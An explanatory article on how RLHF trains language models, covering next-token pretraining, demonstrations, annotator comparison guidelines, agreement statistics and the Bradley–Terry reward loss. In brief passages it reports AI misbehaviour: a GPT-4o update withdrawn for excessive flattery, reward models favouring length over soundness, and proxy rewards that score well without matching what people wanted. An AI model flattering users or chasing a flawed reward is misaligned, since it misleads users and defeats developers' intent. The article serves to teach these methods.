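# How human preference comparisons train language models to choose among coherent responses

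## What can a language model do before anyone compares its responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between samples of its behaviour. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF. Most leading developers have used some form of it since, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

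A language model already writes fluent prose and usually answers the question before any annotator (a person who compares responses) sees its output. It gets these abilities from two earlier kinds of training, one on ordinary text and one on example replies.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In 2022 a model's vocabulary often held around 50,000 of them, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage s, made of tokens s₁ to sₖ, is therefore a product, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians,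 write in this form:

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Training runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Repeated small adjustments to the model's parameters over the whole body of text lower the average penalty. A model with only this training is called a base model.

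Learning to predict published text teaches a model to write coherently. Most published sentences are grammatical and stay on their subject, so the model can predict them well only by giving low probability to ungrammatical or off-topic continuations. It learns many facts the same way, since it can more easily predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" if it has stored that fact in some form. But the training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token in an existing document, not on whether the text would help a reader.

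A base model may respond to a question with more questions. In Lambert's example, "What is the capital of France?" may lead to "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question about Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, because such questions often appear in lists. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more phrases like the request. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that this happens because predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user has in mind.

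Larger models do this too. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to an executive order, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped.

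### Imitating example replies

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies, and continue training the model on them with the same next-token penalty. Unlike in the earlier training, special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, so that questions always appear in the same format. The penalty also normally counts only the tokens of the reply, because the aim is to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask.

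*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, and the demonstration set had roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and others written by the contractors. Fine-tuning on this small set was enough for annotators to judge the model better than GPT-3, even when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. Demonstration sets have since grown. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, most written by other language models.

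The 13,000 examples may have such a large effect because they mainly make the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, rather than adding to it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that all of InstructGPT's additional training, including RLHF, used less than 2% of the computation and data used for the original text prediction, and concludes that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert accepts a version of this view for such light training but thinks it fits the strongest recent models less well, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of their computation.

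Supervised fine-tuning also has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are expensive, and that for qualities such as tone or safety, there is seldom one correct reply that a person could write out. It is often easier to say which of two replies is better. Supervised fine-tuning also has a mathematical limit, which an example can show.

### Two coherent replies

Suppose a user with a cold has started taking antibiotics left over from an earlier illness and asks how many days to take them. Reply A tells the user to take them for seven days and finish the course even if the symptoms go away sooner. Reply B explains that antibiotics do not treat colds but can still cause side effects, and that a pharmacist or doctor can advise on the doses already taken.

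Only Reply B is sound. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work on viruses, according to *Healthy Habits*, an advice page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The agency also tells patients not to save antibiotics for later, since taking the wrong medicine may delay the right treatment. Still, both replies are coherent, meaning that they are fluent, make sense as English and stay on topic. Reply A even answers the question more directly, because the user asked for a number of days and Reply A gives one.

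The model's probabilities do not determine which reply is better either. They reflect what kind of text tends to follow such a question, and plenty of writing about antibiotics gives a number of days. They also depend on length. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply of 20 tokens has a total probability of about one in a million, and a reply of 40 tokens about one in a trillion. Reply B needs more words because it corrects a mistake, and those extra words lower its probability regardless of its medical merit.

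Demonstrations help only in part. If a contractor writes reply B as the example answer to this prompt, fine-tuning makes its tokens more likely. The penalty for that example has no term for reply A, which loses probability only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. The example therefore gives the model a good answer to copy without showing it that a particular fluent answer was bad. Lambert similarly says that fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts predictions token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

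### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

Lambert illustrates the terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater roughly at random. After many trials it turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, because those actions have led to more reward.

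For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a complete response y. The policy π(y | x) is the model itself, since the product of token probabilities given earlier is the probability of each response. Unlike the thermostat, which acts repeatedly, the model usually acts once per trial and gets a single reward r(x, y) for the whole response. Training is meant to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over possible responses, weighted by their probability under the policy.

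Suppose a policy produces only the two antibiotic replies, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and A earns −1 while B earns +1. The expected reward is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the expected reward rises to 0.8. The model can write both replies before and after training, but training makes it choose B far more often.

The arithmetic starts from known rewards of −1 and +1. A thermostat's designer can write a one-line rule that computes the reward from a thermometer reading, but nobody has a formula for scoring a reply about antibiotics.

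### Learning the reward from choices

Researchers encountered this problem in robotics and games before chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple substitute will often reward behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. OpenAI added in its announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, that a goal that is only slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

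Nobody could demonstrate how to move to a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person could in principle reward every action, and earlier researchers had trained simpler systems on human scores, but the newer systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, trained a neural network to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward for the rest.

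A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked "the one in which better things happen". The contractor could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell". A typical choice took three to five seconds. As the choices came in, the reward network kept training on them, and the policy kept training on the network's latest predictions.

The researchers first tried the method on tasks that already had a formula for success, which they hid from the system and used to grade it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure run to the right, training on 700 human comparisons typically worked only slightly less well than training on 700 error-free comparisons generated from the formula. Training on the error-free comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the formula. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the human comparisons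 worked better than the error-free ones, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that was standing upright.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, the system trained on human feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks deserve little weight.

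The more telling test was a behaviour for which no formula existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. This shows that a person who can recognise a good backflip can train a machine to do one, even if they can't perform it or define it in code. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result does not show what untrained annotators can teach.

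People compared clips instead of rating them out of ten because they found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. On the robotics tasks, where the size of the true reward varied widely, a network also learned more from which clip was better than from exact totals. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was reliably better.

When the researchers gathered all the comparisons before the policy had developed, the reward network captured only part of the goal. One system trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

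### From video clips to text

OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019, and work on summarising text followed. Ouyang and colleagues then used it in 2022 for general instructions, in a sequence that became the standard outline:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The base model trains on demonstrations, which gives it the habit of answering. The result is the starting policy, and a fixed copy of it serves as the reference model.
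2. **Reward modelling.** The model writes several responses to the same prompt and annotators rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and gives any response a single number. InstructGPT's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. **Policy training.** The policy answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no annotator involved. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model.

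An annotator who prefers reply B to reply A influences the language model only indirectly. Developers fit a reward model's scores to many thousands of these choices, then use the scores to train the language model. They can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's replies and repeat the process.

Training recipes have become longer since 2022. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and then added training on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a response matches the known answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, relied on such checks for most of its reinforcement learning. For general requests, which had no automatic check, its developers also used reward models trained on preferences.

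## How do annotators choose between two coherent responses?

A preference comparison is a record of a prompt, two or more responses to it, and the one an annotator chose. A developer first decides whose prompts to use, which responses to show and what to tell the annotator, and later decides which choices to discard. Published projects have made these decisions differently, so an annotator looking at the two replies about antibiotics might pick B in one project, hesitate in another and have to skip the comparison in a third.

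### Where the prompts and responses come from

Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues filtered out prompts with personal details, dropped near-duplicates and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. Contractors wrote the rest, about 6,600 of the 33,000 prompts behind the comparisons. In almost half of their prompts, customers asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. About one in eight was an open question like the one about antibiotics.

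The model then writes several responses to each prompt. It picks each token partly by chance, so the same model can produce both Reply A and Reply B.

An annotator working on a customer's prompt has to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong, and asked annotators to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. The AI company Anthropic avoided the problem by having annotators ask their own questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the set-up. An annotator chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn the annotator picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

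Annotators who write their own prompts know what they meant, but they may also favour replies that agree with them. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* (as of 2026) lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

The chip maker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the few large public collections of human comparisons. The latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), takes its prompts from two public archives of real users' conversations with chatbots. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

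HelpSteer3's annotators had to flag and skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose, so the antibiotics question could not have been among the prompts they judged. Under this rule, annotators don't have to judge matters outside their competence. But a reward model trained only on this data would have to score medical replies by extrapolating from other subjects.

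### What the annotator sees and is told

InstructGPT's annotators used two kinds of screen. On one, they read a single response, rated its quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On the other, they ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst, and the reward model was trained only on these rankings.

Annotators' instructions range from a few lines to many pages. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a novel. The instructions added little beyond a rule against choosing sexually explicit or offensive text. Annotators learned the rest from example comparisons that the researchers had made.

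Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a large and varied set of judgements would make up for lighter checking. They told annotators that lying isn't helpful and to distrust statistics and web links. They also said that on sensitive questions the assistant should be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice, which clearly favours Reply B because it sends the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

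InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when comparing responses for training, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the evaluation rules, a much more helpful response could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. An annotator following those rules would have had to choose Reply B. Under the training rules, an annotator who thought a direct answer was more helpful could have justified choosing Reply A. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting safety first during training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

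The order of priorities also matters in the guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which told annotators to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If a question had a false premise, annotators were to prefer the response that pushed back on it, which again points to Reply B. But this rule came under correctness, which ranked below instruction-following, so an annotator who applied the list mechanically could have chosen Reply A because only it gave a number of days, as the user had asked.

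Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators had to put overall helpfulness first and weigh how much each mistake mattered instead of counting mistakes. Suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the response naming Spain, because the user asked who won.

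In HelpSteer3, about half of the choices depended at least partly on correctness, judging by the short reasons that annotators had to write. About 49% of these reasons contained words such as "accurate" or "incorrect", and for science questions the figure was 62%. About 49% of all reasons mentioned clarity, relevance or format, and 31% mentioned length or detail. These figures are probably too low, because a keyword count misses reasons expressed in other words. Length came up often even though the guidelines said it should seldom affect the choice by itself. However, an annotator who praises a "detailed" reply may simply mean that it left nothing out.

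Annotators don't always choose the response they would want to receive. For just over a quarter of their comparisons, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful reply, so the researchers could explore its failures in depth. They later advised others against this format because it produced many conversations that got steadily worse and few examples of a model handling a hostile user well.

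### Pairs, rankings and degrees of preference

In the simplest format, an annotator chooses between two responses. But reading the prompt takes time, and an annotator who has already read it can judge more responses with little extra work. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had annotators choose the best of four. This choice shows that one response is preferred to the other three, but not how those three rank.

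InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not independent evidence, since an annotator who misreads the prompt can get all of them wrong.

Another way to get more from each comparison is to ask how much better one response is. Anthropic's annotators chose among eight positions between "A is much better" and "B is much better". HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 used six, numbered from −3 to 3 with no zero, plus an option for when neither response was valid.

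| Project | What the annotator does | Can the annotator declare a tie? | What trains the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picks the best of four | No | The pick |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranks four to nine | Yes | Every pair that is not tied |
| Bai and colleagues | Places a preference on an eight-point scale | No | The direction of the preference, unless it is the weakest possible |
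| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Places a preference on a six-point scale | No | The average of three annotators, unless it rounds to zero |

Projects handle ties differently. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark similar responses as tied, then dropped those pairs from training. The HelpSteer2 team removed the option because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences, and told them to prefer the shorter response if they found none. In 22% of HelpSteer2's comparisons, however, annotators' preferences cancelled out and the average rounded to zero, so the team left those comparisons out of training too.

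How strongly annotators prefer a response is harder to interpret than which response they prefer. In most of HelpSteer3, annotators tended to call one response "better" rather than "slightly better", but in the multilingual part their average ratings clustered around zero. The multilingual annotators came from a different company. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained people to use the scale differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Anthropic avoided this problem by using strength only to discard the weakest preferences and weighting the rest equally.

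### Why choices displaced ratings

Ziegler and colleagues first had annotators rate each response from 1 to 10, but gave this up, partly because two good annotators could use the scale differently. Suppose a strict annotator gives Reply A a 3 and Reply B a 6, while a generous one gives them 7 and 9. They agree that B is better. But if the researchers pool the scores, the generous annotator's 7 for Reply A is higher than the strict annotator's 6 for Reply B.

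Scores also drifted during training because annotators adjusted to the model's responses as it changed, so a 7 late in the project did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. And when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could give those scores without reading and still look reliable. Choosing between responses avoids the problem of differing scales, because annotators only have to agree on the order.

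HelpSteer2 allows a more direct test, because its annotators both rated each response from 1 to 5 and compared the two. The methods mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. But when both responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

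Ratings are still useful. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2's ratings and on its comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Those trained on comparisons alone scored between 91.5% and 92.7%, and the best model used both and scored 94.1%. The differences are small, and the HelpSteer3 team argued in 2025 that RewardBench had become too easy and contained clues unrelated to quality. Still, careful ratings evidently contain much of the same information as comparisons. Lambert describes the usual practice as training on comparisons and keeping ratings as supplementary data.

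### How often annotators agree

Agreement figures mean little without the rate that guessing would produce. Two people choosing at random between two responses agree half the time, and with four responses they agree a quarter of the time. One way to put the formats on a common scale is to calculate how far agreement gets from chance towards certainty:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, 62% agreement on a four-way choice becomes (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 49%.

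| Study | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Distance from chance to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Two annotators | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | An author and an annotator | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| | Two authors | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two annotators | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| | An author and an annotator | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | Two authors | 61% | 25% | 48% |
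| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| | Two annotators from outside the training group | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and an annotator | 63% | 50% | 26% |

The studies used different tasks and responses, so small differences between their agreement rates mean little. But even Ziegler and colleagues, who designed the task in their 2019 study and tried to be consistent, reached a level of agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. InstructGPT's annotators did about as well. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the task rather than careless work. Ziegler and colleagues point out that one summary may be more accurate while another covers more of the important points, and people weigh these qualities differently. Choosing is harder when both responses come from the same model, because they are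 often close in quality.

When comparing summaries in the 2019 study, annotators agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which suggests they shared a standard the researchers did not intend. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were quickly checking whether a summary copied sentences from the original, so high agreement can mean that annotators share a shortcut.

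Low agreement can also be a misleading sign of an annotator's quality. Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement rate poor, but found that annotators who often raised difficult topics tended to score lower because their comparisons were harder. A developer who dismissed annotators for low agreement might lose those who asked the most useful questions.

### Quality control

The usual way to check annotators is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already trusts. In the 2019 project, the data company Scale AI had a small trusted group judge many examples and kept those on which several members agreed. It added these to the work of a larger pool of freelancers, tracked how each person did and removed those who did badly. The test questions were hard to spot at first because they used text from the original model, but they became easier to tell apart from the real work as training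 changed the model's writing.

OpenAI did more of its checking before hiring. Candidates for annotation work on InstructGPT ranked responses, flagged sensitive text, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Researchers compared the candidates' rankings and flags with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. It is unclear how much this screening improved consistency, since the outside annotators, who took no such test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the annotators who passed it.

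Anthropic found test questions impractical for open-ended conversations, where every annotator discusses something different. Its researchers instead read writing samples from the roughly 20 annotators who had produced about 80% of the data, assuming that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

A developer can also ask several people to compare the same pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The OpenAI team still usually collected one judgement per pair, because the same budget could then cover three times as many pairs.

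HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators score each pair, then kept the three scores closest together. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair. Otherwise, it rounded their average. For example, scores of −3, 1, 2 and 2 would be reduced to 1, 2 and 2, giving a rounded preference of 2. A pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three span four points.

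This filtering greatly increases the reported agreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and which penalises large disagreements most. HelpSteer2's raw scores had a kappa of 0.489. Removing outlying scores and widely disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average of zero raised it to 0.878. The higher figures describe only the judgements left after filtering, so they do not show that annotators found the original choices easy.

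Filtering does not clearly produce a better model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out annotators with low agreement did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that reward models improved summaries more when their training data included a range of agreement levels. These results suggest that disputed pairs can contain useful information about how close two responses are, but both results concern summaries, and filtering may work better for other tasks.

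### Why the responses should come from the current model

A reward model learns from responses that annotators have compared, but it then has to score whatever the policy writes. If training has changed the policy a lot, the old comparisons may no longer be relevant. For example, once a model has stopped recommending antibiotics for colds, it learns little from more comparisons between a reply that recommends them and one that doesn't. It may need comparisons between two sound replies, one of which puts a page of warnings before the advice.

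Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting some comparisons throughout training and others only from the original model. For continuing stories in a given style, the two methods worked equally well. For summaries, annotators preferred the model trained on fresh comparisons about two-thirds of the time, though the researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs. Collecting comparisons throughout training also made the software harder to run and the annotators harder to check, since a poor annotator's choices could enter training before anyone noticed. The researchers recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead and training the model between batches, so that each new batch comes from the improved model.

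In its 2022 project, Anthropic added 22,000 comparisons of replies from successive models, in roughly weekly rounds over about five weeks. The new data contained more high-quality replies, and annotators preferred the resulting models. The annotators had probably improved over the same period, which complicates the result, but another experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported it.

Lambert says developers widely assume that comparisons should use responses from the current model or its close relatives, but that the need for this is not well documented. The HelpSteer2 dataset is a partial counterexample. NVIDIA used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although its responses were not fresh samples from that model, and in October 2024 the trained version led Arena Hard, an automated test of answers to difficult prompts. A model can evidently learn a good deal from comparisons of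 other models' responses, which helps explain why smaller teams rely on public datasets.

### Who the annotators are and what they cost

Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic relied mainly on US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage.

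HelpSteer3 used a much larger group, with more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions went to people who had worked as software engineers. However, 85% of the annotators for general requests were in the United States, Britain or Canada, so they may represent a narrow range of users.

Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example price for a smaller contract with a data company. Comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer and the company use the first batches to refine the instructions, and the developer often discards much of that early data. The developer aims to see the data visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If its training software isn't ready by then, it may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Larger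 projects cost millions of dollars, and Lambert thinks a substantial part of that money buys data that developers never use to train a final model.

The cost limits who can study the method. Contracts also often prohibit developers from publishing the data. In 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many smaller teams use another AI model's judgements instead of human ones.

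### Paid comparisons and users' ratings

Chatbot companies can also collect opinions from their users at little cost. Some occasionally show a user two responses and ask which is better. This is an ordinary preference comparison, except that the person judging is the one who needed the answer. More often, the user sees a single response with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

A thumbs-up records much less than a comparison. Lambert describes it as a single bit in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. A thumbs-up does not show what the user would have thought of another response, so it shares some of the problems of the 1-to-10 scale. One user may approve of anything adequate, while another clicks only when annoyed. A good answer to a hard question may also get a thumbs-down when a mediocre answer to an easy question would not. Developers can train directly on these ratings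 with methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each response.

Paid annotators and users also judge responses differently. A paid annotator has instructions, often has time to look things up, and may have to give a reason. A user has no instructions and doesn't have to give a reason, but knows what the question was for. The user with a cold might give Reply A a thumbs-up for its quick, clear answer and never learn that the pills did nothing. Some companies use these ratings only to measure a model's performance, while others train on them. OpenAI trained partly on such ratings for a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew because it was too flattering.

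## How do many choices become one reward score?

Most developers turn annotators' choices into reward scores with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula assumes that every item has a hidden, positive strength p. The probability that someone prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength:

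P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with strength 3 should therefore beat an item with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, so Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook, replaces each strength with e^r, where r is the reward score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

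The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of −2 gives about 12%. Conversely, if a share P of annotators prefers A, the matching gap is ln(P / (1 − P)).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) derives the same formula from an assumption about human error. Each response has a fixed value, but the annotator perceives that value plus some random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). The derivation makes the strong assumption that each response has the same value for all annotators, who disagree only because of these errors.

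### Fitting the scores to the choices

Suppose a reward model gives Reply B, the sound reply about antibiotics, a score of 1.2 and Reply A a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer Reply B with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the annotator does choose Reply B, the training loss is:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = −log 0.69 = 0.37

If the annotator chooses Reply A instead, the gap is −0.8, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17.

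Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. If P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, the slope of the loss is −(1 − P) for the chosen response's score and +(1 − P) for the rejected response's score. Training therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, which is larger when P is smaller.

In the example, the slope is −0.31 for Reply B's score and +0.31 for Reply A's. A step of 0.1 times the slope raises Reply B's score from 1.2 to 1.231 and lowers Reply A's from 0.4 to 0.369. The predicted probability rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.35. If the annotator had chosen Reply A, the same step would have moved each score by 0.069 in the opposite direction.

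| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the choice | Loss | Size of the slope for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of many independent choices is the product of their probabilities, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. Minimising the average loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

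When annotators disagree about a pair, their choices push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions. If seven in ten choose Reply B, the pushes balance when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that an annotator will choose B, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If all ten choose Reply B, those choices keep widening the gap, and only other comparisons or stopping training early will limit it.

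Training adjusts the parameters of a network, not two stored scores, so a step that raises Reply B's score also raises the scores of other responses that the network represents in a similar way. This lets a reward model score responses that no annotator has compared. It can also lead the model to reward length instead of soundness, because Reply B is both longer and sounder than Reply A, and one comparison can't show which difference mattered.

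### Choices among four and full rankings

The same strengths give the probability of picking one response from a larger set. For a best-of-four choice, like those Ziegler and colleagues collected, the probability is e^r for the chosen response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Suppose the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5. The model gives the top response a 52% chance of being picked, and if the annotator picks it, the loss is 0.66. Training then raises its score and lowers the other three, with the second-highest score falling most.

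A full ranking is a series of such choices. The annotator picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With the scores above, the probability of ranking the responses in that order is 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.62, or about 15%, compared with 4% if every order were equally likely. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and with two responses it reduces to Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss based on this model.

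OpenAI split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs and applied the ordinary loss to each one. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. So they kept all the pairs from one ranking together and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine responses, which has 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which has 6.

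None of these losses uses the strength of a preference. Meta tried to include it in Llama 2, in 2023, by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In Lambert's example, an annotator rates the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin m is 3. A gap of 0.8 between their reward scores would then give a loss of 2.3, instead of 0.37 without the margin, and training would keep pushing the scores apart well after it would normally ease off. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the models and data grew.

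### How a language model produces a single number

A reward model usually starts as a language model. At each token in a prompt and response, the network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text up to that point. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The final layer normally converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

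To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers usually use the hidden state at the last token, because the network processes text from left to right and only that state is computed from the whole response. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network is held fixed, fitting the head is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. However, developers usually train the whole network along with the head.

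Lambert says that training usually takes a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass sometimes helped. The basic design has changed little. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, still uses a head that outputs a single number and the Bradley–Terry loss, adding only a record of someone using each site.

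Some reward models give more than one score per response. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled right or wrong and estimates at every token the probability that the answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers can also omit the scoring head and ask a language model to compare two responses in words, which needs no training but takes more compute to run.

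### How accurate are reward models?

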